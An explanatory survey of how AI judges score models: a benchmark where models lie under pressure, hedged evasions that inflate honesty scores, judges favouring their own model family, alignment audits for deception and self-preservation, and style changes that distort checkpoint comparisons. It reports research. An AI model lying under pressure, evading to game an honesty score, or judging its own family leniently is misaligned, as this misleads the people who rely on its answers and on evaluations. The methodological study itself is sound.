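2. A judge reads each answer and records which value of the proposition it commits to, if any.
3. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from a consistent belief, the example counts as a lie.

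The judge does not have to decide whether an answer is honest. Ren and colleagues considered asking it directly whether the statement and the belief agreed, but found this unreliable.

They found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A benchmark that scored only accuracy would have shown improvement and missed the decline in honesty.

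Wording can still affect the second step. The judge treats phrases such as "some people say" as no commitment, so a sufficiently hedged falsehood counts as evasion rather than lying. The headline honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that always evaded would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46%. At least 27 points of Claude's score therefore came from examples where it evaded or had no consistent belief. If a new checkpoint scores higher, a developer should check whether it tells the truth more often or just commits itself less.

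Ren and colleagues validated the judge by labelling 150 examples by hand at every step that used the judge. Their final result matched the automated one in 86.4% of examples. The 13.6% disagreement is larger than the gap between many models with neighbouring scores, such as GPT-4o, which lied in 44.5% of examples, and GPT-4.5, which lied in 43.5%. The 150 examples also came from all the models together, so there were too few from each to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style than on another's. A developer would need to know this before using human labels to correct the scores.

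## Whether judges favour their own model family

A judge may also treat two models differently because it is related to one of them. Models that a developer releases under one name, such as Claude, Llama or Qwen, form a family. A judge shows same-family preference when it favours its own family's answers more than their quality justifies, and self-preference when it does this for answers it wrote itself.

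Differences in answer quality make favouritism hard to measure. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers 62% of the time, the judge may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to control for quality by rewriting answers, so later researchers have used crossed designs, in which every judge scores every candidate.

### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 general prompts, and no judge scored answers it had written itself. Every judge compared the answers from every pair of families on every prompt, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. A judge's support for a family is the win rate it gives that family, from 0 to 1.

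| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift | Naive figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | about 0.06 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | about 0.06 |

The naive measure of same-family bias compares the scores one judge gives to different model families. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average, a gap of 0.160. But the other judges also rated Qwen highly, at 0.544. Comparing Qwen's judge with the other judges on Qwen alone gives a difference of 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, less than half the naive figure.

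Yi shows the opposite error. Its lift is as large as Qwen's because the other judges scored Yi's answers much lower. The Yi judge's scores alone make it look neutral, since it scored Yi almost exactly the same as the other models.

The algebra shows why the two figures differ. Each comparison shares out one point, so a judge's average support across the four families is always 0.5, and the support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c* is

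P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + b(*c*) + g(*j*, *c*).

Here b(*c*) is how much better or worse than average family *c* does with all the judges, and g(*j*, *c*) is whatever this judge adds for this family. The b values sum to zero across families, and the g values sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. For any family *f*, the other three values in each of these sums therefore average minus one third of its own. Subtracting gives

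- within one judge: P(*f*, *f*) − average of P(*f*, *c*) over the other candidates = 4/3 × (b(*f*) + g(*f*, *f*));
- across judges: P(*f*, *f*) − average of P(*j*, *f*) over the other judges = 4/3 × g(*f*, *f*).

Comparing scores across judges cancels b(*f*), the family's general strength, because every judge scores the same family. The naive figures correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so they mostly measured which family wrote better answers. The lifts correlated with strength at only −0.24.

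Averaged over the four families, the lift was 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

### What could still produce a lift

The lift corrects for a family's average quality, but Qwen's judge might still be better than the others at spotting the prompts on which Qwen deserves to win. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had three annotators label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. They dropped one annotator under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those could be used in a regression predicting the judges' support.

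The coefficient for a judge sharing the candidate's model family was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it. If visible quality had explained the preference, the coefficient should have fallen when the label was added. But the two annotators agreed only moderately, so their labels could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Each judge's lift is measured relative to the other judges, so a neutral judge can show a lift if the others favour their own families. Suppose three judges each score their own family 6 points too high and each of the other families 2 points too low, while the fourth judge is neutral. The fourth family then scores 2 points lower with the other judges than with its own, so the neutral judge shows a lift of 2 points. Llama's lift of 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0, is small enough that much of it could arise this way. This effect can't explain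 all of the larger lifts, because it only occurs if some judges do favour their own families.

Position bias has the opposite effect on the estimate. The judges reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma's judge did so on 78.8%. A reversed pair counts as a tie, so any family preference on it doesn't show up in the average. On pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 0.211. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as a corrected estimate, because the stable pairs are a selected set with many verdicts from Qwen and few from Gemma.

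The size of the effect also depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing Qwen's judge cut the overall lift to 0.037. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231.

### Familiar text

Judges may favour answers from their own model family because the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so experimenters can measure how predictable an answer is to the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured this over the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so a typical token was about twice as likely in the own-family answers.

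Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

The researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable doesn't cause the effect. Something else, such as shared training data, might make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Predictable text may also be better in ways the judge should reward. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

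An experiment with 2026 models suggests that judges favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from clinicians and rank all eight answers without names. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. When the researchers showed the models' names on 200 of the questions, the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding names therefore removes little or none of the preference.

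Judges also ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes the judge's own answer, so it can't show how much judges favour the other model in their family. The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study has no human measure of quality.

### Gold judgments

A crossed panel compares judges only with one another, so determining which of them is right requires an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdicts of three other models as a "gold" judgment. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them.

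In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers by the gold judges' standard, even though it rated them higher than its opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, did. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave it 54.5%. Without the gold judges' figure, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself. Gaps this small could be chance with 500 prompts, but the same misreading could occur in any panel whose only reference is other contestants.

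The three language models that set the gold standard may share a bias. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the gold standard agreed with human choices 74% of the time. Both answers in each pair came from Llama models, so the check couldn't show whether the gold judges favour one model family.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the one on familiarity described above. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for a small Llama model and from 8.4 to 5.9 for a small Qwen model. This supports the idea that wording accounts for part of the preference, though they used a text-embedding model rather than human readers to check that the rewriting preserved content.

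In their data, self-preference shrank as model size increased, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 for one with 14 billion. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite across 20 models, with greater ability often unrelated to self-preference or associated with more of it.

The two results may be compatible. Yang's team only analysed judges that could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time, and a half-billion-parameter model might well fail that test. The team also measured preference only on pairs of answers that two benchmark judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A large model may therefore be less biased than a tiny one that can barely judge, but no less biased than other capable models.

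### Expert ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the standard. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then served as judges. A regression splits each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = judge's general level + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a sibling wrote it) + adjustment for the criterion + error.

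The general level accounts for a judge's leniency or harshness, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. At equal human-rated quality, γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. This favouritism raised scores only slightly, but the gaps between models were also small. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the size of the increase.

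This method assumes that people and judges share every preference except the one for family. If a judge likes markdown more than people do, and models in its family use a lot of it, that preference will show up in the regression as family bias. Controlling for length left the estimates almost unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that style could still influence them. A developer who wants to fix the judge would need to know which preference it has, because putting all answers into one format would remove a preference for markdown but not a preference for family.

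### Criteria that a program can check

When the criteria are objective, a judge's verdicts can be checked against a program's. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used instructions such as "no commas" from the IFEval benchmark and software tests from LiveCodeBench. They measured how often a judge marked failed criteria as passed. The family ratio is the rate of these false passes for other models in the judge's family divided by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and any other value is a form of differential judge error.

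They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on more subjective criteria. A program can't check these criteria, so they used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference.

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
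| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The two OpenAI judges stand out on code, but favouritism may not be the only reason. GPT-5 judged 97% of the software tests correctly, so it passed few failing answers from any model, and a few extra mistakes can produce a large ratio. Strong models' failures also tend to be subtler and so harder for any judge to catch.

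Pombal and colleagues checked the second point by grouping answers by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell from about 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, too close to 1 to rule out chance. Difficulty may therefore explain much of gpt-oss-120b's result but not GPT-5's.

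More reasoning didn't remove the preference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more on the instruction benchmark, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but the ratio for its own answers also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

Predictability was again only part of the explanation. Among the answers most predictable to the judges, the ratio for their own answers was still 1.48 on code, but only 1.03 on the medical conversations.

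The medical results are the most relevant to safety scoring. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on criteria that describe a merit, and stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. Safety rubrics mostly describe faults and often require subjective judgment, so a developer shouldn't expect a detailed rubric to remove self-preference.

### Judges that are neutral or harsh towards their own

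Not all judges favour their own model family. The Llama and Mistral families were neutral, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their human ratings justified. The effect was largest for faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its source), where people saw little difference between the models but Llama 3 8B still marked its own answers down.

In the medical results above, the ratios for Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are below 1, so these judges were stricter with models from their own family than with unrelated models. A low ratio can also mean that a family's failures are easy to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues repeated the test on each judge's own answers, comparing them only with answers from models of similar quality. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio stayed at 0.71, but the ratio for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model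 in Sonnet's family, rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so its apparent strictness with its own answers had depended on which models they were compared with.

A judge's measured bias towards its own answers can reverse direction depending on whether it scores or ranks them. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score but still places its own near the top.

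### Family preference in alignment audits

General leniency matters more in alignment audits, where judges usually give scores instead of picking winners. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), an auditor model puts the model under test in a simulated scenario, such as an office with evidence of fraud. A judge then scores the transcript for deception, self-preservation and other misaligned behaviour.

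For its first comparison of 14 models, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges: two of its own (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), two from OpenAI (GPT-5 and o4-mini) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each auditor ran every tested model through 111 scenarios, and every judge scored all 555 transcripts for each model, giving 2,775 scores per model.

With scores like these, an evaluator has to subtract a judge's leniency towards everyone before looking for a family preference. In this invented example, a higher score means worse behaviour:

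| | Model from family A | Model from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Judge from family B | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Judge A is 0.6 points more lenient than judge B on the model from A's family and 0.1 points more lenient on the model from B's. The 0.5-point difference may reflect a family preference, but two judges aren't enough to show which of them has it. Judge A may favour its own family's model, or judge B may be stricter overall and favour its own.

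Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured their own family. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs. This pattern suggests bias in GPT-5 more than in the Claude judges. If the Claude judges had favoured Claude models, GPT-5 should have disagreed with them about those models as well. The other OpenAI judge, o4-mini, gave lower misalignment scores to all models, which reflects general leniency rather than family preference.

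Anthropic describes GPT-5's pattern only as potential bias, and it had no human labels to show which judge was right. Another possible explanation, which wouldn't apply to chat scores, is that models from one developer have learned the same idea of acceptable conduct, so GPT-5 would find fewer problems in the behaviour of other OpenAI models. Whether that is an error depends on whose definition of misalignment the evaluator wants to apply.

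Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) changed the judging panel to one model from each of three developers: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The announcement gives scores averaged across the judges but no new analysis of family bias.

The new panel is more balanced than the old one, which had two judges each from Anthropic and OpenAI but only one from Google. Averaging reduces any family bias but doesn't remove it, and the remaining bias affects only the families on the panel. If each judge scored models from its own family 0.03 too low on Petri's scale from 0 to 1, the average would fall by 0.01 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but would not change for xAI's Grok 4. A bias of that size would matter only in close comparisons.

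### Two graders, two readings of a rubric

Judges from different families can also disagree for reasons unrelated to family. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether models treat opposing political requests even-handedly. Because Claude was grading Claude models, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check.

The graders' biggest disagreement on even-handedness was over Llama 4, which belongs to neither grader's family. Anthropic read the answers and found that the graders had applied the rubric differently. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but never engaged with the request, or when both were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

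Some of the disagreement between the graders may also come from how their grades were calculated. Claude's grades were based on the probabilities it assigned to each verdict, while GPT-5's were based only on the verdict it wrote, so Anthropic couldn't set the same threshold for both.

Grading with a second model is useful here because it reveals an ambiguity in the rubric. Using GPT-5 instead of Claude would have swapped one reading of "even-handed" for another without making the grading neutral, and the change would have affected Llama 4 most.

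### When a judge from another family is enough

An outside judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may introduce a larger error. In the medical scores from Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 scored about 71 out of 100 on the reference, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 40. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 as a judge overrated itself by 4.6 points and overrated Maverick by 2.5, which widened the gap between them by about 2 points. Gemma 3 27B, which is related to neither, underrated GPT-5 by 7.5 points and overrated Maverick by 4.1, which narrowed the gap by nearly 12 points.

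In this case, the judge scoring its own model family came closer to the reference than Gemma, the independent judge, did. Ordinary judging errors could explain this without any bias against GPT-5. Such errors make differences between models look smaller, and Gemma scored the best models below the reference and the worst above it.

A judge from outside both candidates' model families is a good choice if it is accurate on the task. Evaluators can check for family bias by having two such judges, from different families, score the same sample. If the gap between the candidates is about the same with both judges, the judges' families are unlikely to explain it. If the gap changes, the evaluator should read the disputed answers, as Anthropic did, before deciding which judge to trust. The judging prompt can also affect scores. Anthropic had tuned Petri's judging instructions for Claude Opus 4.1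 and thinks this may partly explain o4-mini's poor results.

Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee independence. Pombal and colleagues point out that a judge can also favour models trained on text it generated, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones. When checking for same-family bias, a Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-5's answers might belong with GPT-5 rather than with Llama.

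A judge from the same family can still be acceptable when a developer compares two checkpoints of the same model. If the judge gives both checkpoints the same undeserved bonus, the difference between their scores is unaffected. But the bonus may differ between checkpoints if it depends on how familiar the text is to the judge. Training that makes a checkpoint write more like the judge could then raise its score even if its conduct hasn't changed.

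## When a change of style between checkpoints looks like a change of values

Familiar text is only one reason a judge's error rate can differ between checkpoints. Any change in how the model writes can have the same effect if the judge makes more mistakes on one style than on the other.

### When errors cancel

Suppose two checkpoints each give unsafe answers to 20% of prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers from both. The second checkpoint has learned to open its answers with an apology, which many safety judges treat as a sign of safety. The judge therefore catches 90% of the first checkpoint's unsafe answers but only 70% of the second's. With 1,000 prompts, the counts are:

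| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 180 | 140 |
| Acceptable answers the judge flags | 40 | 40 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 22% | 18% |

The developer sees the measured unsafe rate fall by 4 points, although users can get as much harmful material from the new checkpoint as from the old one. A significance test would not reveal the error. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives z = 2.24, which counts as significant, and more prompts would raise z further.

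The same judge could also hide a decline in safety. If the second checkpoint were unsafe on 25% of prompts, its measured rate would be 21.25%, still below the first checkpoint's 22%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion. With *u*, *s* and *f* again standing for the true unsafe share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, a judge's signed error on one model is

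*f*·(1 − *u*) − (1 − *s*)·*u*.

The error in the comparison is the difference between the judge's signed errors on the two checkpoints. Here the judge scores the first checkpoint 2 points too high and the second 2 points too low, which accounts for the whole 4-point fall.

If *s* and *f* are the same for both checkpoints, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*), so shared errors shrink the difference without reversing it.

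In the formula, the errors that matter most depend on the share of answers that are unsafe. A change in the judge's sensitivity affects only how it scores unsafe answers, and a change in its false positive rate affects only how it scores acceptable ones. When 20% of answers are unsafe, a 5-point change in the false positive rate moves the score as much as a 20-point change in sensitivity. When both checkpoints are nearly always safe, even a small change in the false positive rate can outweigh a real difference between them.

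### How much error rates vary

Crayton measured this kind of distortion in a study of unsupported claims. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer labelled each response using fixed rules, with a language-model judge for ambiguous cases. The scorer did well overall on a balanced sample of 288 responses, with an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses in one condition and 1 of 38 in another.

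On 300 matched cases, a follow-up that expressed certainty appeared to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. In the scores from a second language model, which Crayton used as the reference, the rise was only 2.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, though one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points while the other barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7.

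The reference labels came from a model rather than people, so they could be wrong too. The false positive rates were also calculated from few responses, and a test of whether they differed was inconclusive (p = 0.105). The overstatement on the matched cases is better established, at 7.0 points with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

Fiedler compared a judge's accuracy on two models' answers to academic questions, using Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose labels carry no information scores 0. In biology, Mistral Large as the judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In mathematics, it scored 0.52 and 0.40, a gap that chance could explain. A judge that is usable on one model's answers can therefore be almost useless on another's, and this can happen in some subjects but not others.

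Two checkpoints of one model usually write more alike than Qwen and Gemma do, so a judge's error rates on them should usually be closer. This assumption is least safe after training that deliberately changes style.

### Three reasons a score can move

Suppose an assistant should warn customers that they could lose money on an investment, and a new checkpoint scores lower on whether it gives the warning. The judge may have missed the warning because the model now phrases it casually. The model may now write two sentences instead of twenty, leaving out the warning along with other content. Or it may write as much as before but use the space to promote the investment.

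Only the missed warning is a judge error. A customer who receives two sentences with no mention of risk is worse informed than before, so the developer should count that as a real regression. The developer should also count it as a regression when a model starts guessing at questions it used to decline, even if its guesses are no worse than before.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A developer can replace a judge that misreads casual phrasing, or train a terse model to include the warning. Only the switch to promotion suggests that the model now gives customers' interests less weight.

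### Training a model on style alone

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, only on style and then measured two kinds of behavior that the training didn't target. Han had the model answer Korean prompts, used a rule-based program to rewrite the answers in a short, plain style, and trained the model on 519 of the rewrites.

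| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with bullets | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| Answers with headings | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Median number of sentences | 22 | 2 |
| Median length in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 |

The original length is a minimum because about three quarters of the answers hit the length limit Han had set. In a smaller sample with a much higher limit, the median length was about 1,480 characters.

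The first kind of conduct was guessing about people. KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark for social bias, includes questions whose context doesn't say which person did something, so the right choice is "unknown". The model picks from fixed options and a program reads its choice, so a judge's reaction to style can hardly affect the score.

After the style training, the model answered 19.90% of these questions instead of 18.59%. Stereotyped answers rose from 16.02% to 17.16% of all questions. To see why, Han writes the stereotyped share S as A × L, where A is how often the model answers and L is the share of its answers that are stereotyped. The change then splits exactly into two parts:

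ΔS = L₀·ΔA + A₁·ΔL,

where L₀ is the value of L before training and A₁ is the value of A after it. The first part came to 1.13 points and the second to 0.01. The model was guessing more often, and its guesses were about as stereotyped as before.

The algebra guarantees that the two parts add up, but the second could still be large. Han found that it stayed between 0 and 0.45 points in all seventeen comparisons between trained versions and the original, while the first ranged from −13.42 to +1.47.

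When Han gave the style-trained model safety training, its stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and 517 of those 535 were on questions where it had already given a stereotyped answer. But because it now declined many other questions, the stereotyped share of its answers (L) rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. A developer who tracked only L would wrongly conclude that safety training had made the model more prejudiced.

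By Han's counts, the stereotyped share on the 564 questions that the model answered both times was 93.4% before the safety training and 92.9% after it. The model's choices on these questions hardly changed, but we can't infer from this what it would have chosen on the questions it declined.

### What the control versions showed

Any training on those 519 prompts might have changed how often the model guessed. Han therefore trained control versions on the same prompts with different target answers, running each kind of training three times. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with the original model:

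| Target answers | Change in answer rate, by run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the new style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original answers, unchanged | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Original answers, cut to the new length | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short answers that keep their hedges | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

Only the first of the three style runs differed clearly from the original model. The style runs differed much more clearly from the runs trained on unchanged answers, by 2.34 points (interval 1.18 to 3.60). Training on the prompts with unchanged answers made the model guess less, so comparing the new checkpoint only with the old one would have hidden most of the effect of style.

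The controls don't show which feature of the style was responsible. Shortening the original answers also removed many of their hedges and clarifying questions. The model trained on the shortened answers still wrote about 1,300 characters, so it hadn't learned the brevity that Han wanted to test. The hedged version did write short answers, but its three runs differed so much that their average means little.

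### Shorter answers and missing warnings

The second kind of conduct was disclosing financial risk. Han gave the models prompts about securities and checked the responses for five disclosures based on Korean industry rules, including that investors can lose their principal and that deposit insurance doesn't apply. Han used two text-matching detectors rather than a language-model judge. The strict detector looks for wording close to the industry rules, and the loose one accepts a wider range of phrases.

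Style training lowered the disclosure rate by about 22 points with both detectors, from 27.6% to 6.1% with the strict one and from 36.4% to 14.0% with the loose one. From these figures alone, a developer might conclude that the model had become less careful with customers' money.

Han then told both models how long their answers should be, using a larger set of 192 prompts. These are the remaining differences, in percentage points, between the style-trained model and the original:

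| Requested length | Strict detector | Loose detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 | −5.1 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 | −5.3 |

At 100 and 200 characters, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. At 400 and 800 they were probably real, but much smaller than 22 points. Most of the drop in disclosure therefore also appears when the original model writes less.

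This shows that shorter answers are enough to cause most of the drop. It doesn't prove that they did, because style training might have reduced disclosure in some other way with a similar effect. Han first tried to adjust for length by regression, but abandoned this because the training itself had changed the lengths and the adjustment reversed the sign of the effect.

A model can keep its responses short and still include the warnings. Han trained another version to include them, and its disclosure rate was 60 to 82 points above the original's at every requested length. When asked for 800 characters, it wrote a median of 620, while the original wrote 1,062.

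### When two detectors disagree

The two detectors agreed on the size of the drop in percentage points but not in proportion. The number of disclosures found fell by 78% with the strict detector and by 61% with the loose one. Their overlap also varied greatly between versions of the model:

| Version | Strict detector | Loose detector | Share of loose matches that the strict one also found |
|---|---|---|---|
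| Original | 27.6% | 36.4% | 0.67 |
| Style-trained | 6.1% | 14.0% | 0.44 |
| Further trained to disclose | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0.99 |

Han takes this range (0.44 to 0.99) as a warning that a detector may work better on some checkpoints than others. The warning is sensible, but the range isn't good evidence for it, because the overlap depends on how common disclosures are.

Suppose the strict detector finds 97% of real disclosures and has a false positive rate of 1%, while the loose one finds 98% and has a false positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the overlap would be 0.38 for a model that makes 6% of the required disclosures and 0.96 for one that makes 95%, even though each detector's error rates are the same for both models. The overlap is lower for the first model because false matches make up a much larger share of what the loose detector finds when real disclosures are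 rare.

In one clearer case, a detector missed disclosures because of their wording. The original model tended to write the clause about investor responsibility in a word order that the loose detector couldn't match. This accounts for 13 of the 14 disclosures in its answers that only the strict detector found. The style-trained model's answers contained none that only the strict detector found.

The study is also limited to one model and one training pipeline, in Korean. Nobody has compared the detectors with human labels, so the percentages aren't estimates of how well the model follows the rules. Han tested the control versions only on KoBBQ, so it's unclear how much of the lost disclosure came from the style and how much from the training itself.

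Han also can't verify which checkpoint produced which disclosure answers. The program that collected them took the model's name from its own settings without checking it with the server, and Han had reused the same local connection for different models. The large differences in answer length make it unlikely that one model wrote all the answers, but another team should repeat the disclosure experiment before anyone relies on its exact figures.

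### Checks on a checkpoint comparison

**Put both checkpoints' answers in the same style and score them again.** In the apology example, a developer could strip the apologies from the second checkpoint's answers and add them to the first checkpoint's. If the judge's errors depend only on the apology, the scores would be:

| Style of the answers | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
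| Without apologies | 22% | 22% |
| With apologies | 18% | 18% |

The two checkpoints score the same within each style, although the first comparison gave 22% and 18%. If the second checkpoint were safer, there would still be a gap between the checkpoints in both rows.

The edit has to leave refusals, corrections and warnings in place, so a person should check a sample of the results. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite both checkpoints' answers. Otherwise only one checkpoint's answers take on the rewriter's style, and a judge from the same model family as the rewriter may score them higher for it.

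Restyling can't restore a warning that the model never gave, so a checkpoint that says less will still differ after restyling. A second check is to ask both checkpoints for answers of the same length. If this closes the gap, the change was probably in how much they say. If the gap remains after both checks, a change in what the model includes becomes more likely.

Han's experiment is a good template. It set several lengths in the prompt instead of cutting answers off, which would have removed any warning at the end. It also grouped answers by requested length, because actual length depends partly on a model's training. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a trained model and its baseline both had to stay within 50 words. The developer should still report scores at each model's usual length, since those are the answers users will get.

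A correlation is easier to obtain than an experiment that sets the length of answers, but it is weaker evidence. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares the length of answers with their harm scores among refusals only, so the difference between refusing and complying can't produce the result. Longer refusals tended to have slightly worse scores (r = 0.208). This counts against the idea that the paper's trained models scored as safer just because they wrote more, but the researchers didn't set the lengths.

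**A developer can train a control on style alone.** They train one copy of the old checkpoint on the full safety data and another on harmless prompts answered in the same new style. If both score 18%, the fall from 22% isn't evidence that the safety content of the training worked. The fall could reflect judge error or a real change in conduct, since Han's results show that style training can change conduct. Restyling the control's answers would help to separate the two.

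This is the most expensive check, and one training run isn't enough. Han's hedged versions differed by 4.2 points between runs, more than the fall in the apology example. The developer also needs to confirm that the control has learned the style, because training on Han's cut answers didn't teach it.

Comparing how well judges agree on each checkpoint needs no human labels, but the raw agreement rate can change just because unsafe answers have become rarer. A better version has two judges score the same answers before and after restyling. The content is then fixed, so if their agreement changes by more than it does on a rerun, style is affecting at least one judge's scores. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that style has no effect, since two judges that both favour apologies would make the same errors.

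**A developer can have someone label both checkpoints' answers to the same prompts.** Crayton recommends computing the difference between conditions twice, once from the judge's labels and once from a reference rater's, and reporting how far apart the results are. This tests the difference the developer plans to publish, which a single accuracy figure for the judge doesn't do. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates of around 20% to 30% would take about 292 acceptable answers from each condition.

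### Comparisons between models in system cards

AI companies publish similar comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, scoring better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

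According to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an investigator model tests each model in 2,300 simulated sessions and a separate judge model scores the results on about 30 dimensions. Style can affect the score through the investigator as well as the judge. The investigator reads each answer before choosing its next move, so an apologetic model may face different follow-up questions from a blunt one. Restyling the finished transcripts would test only the effect of style on the judge.

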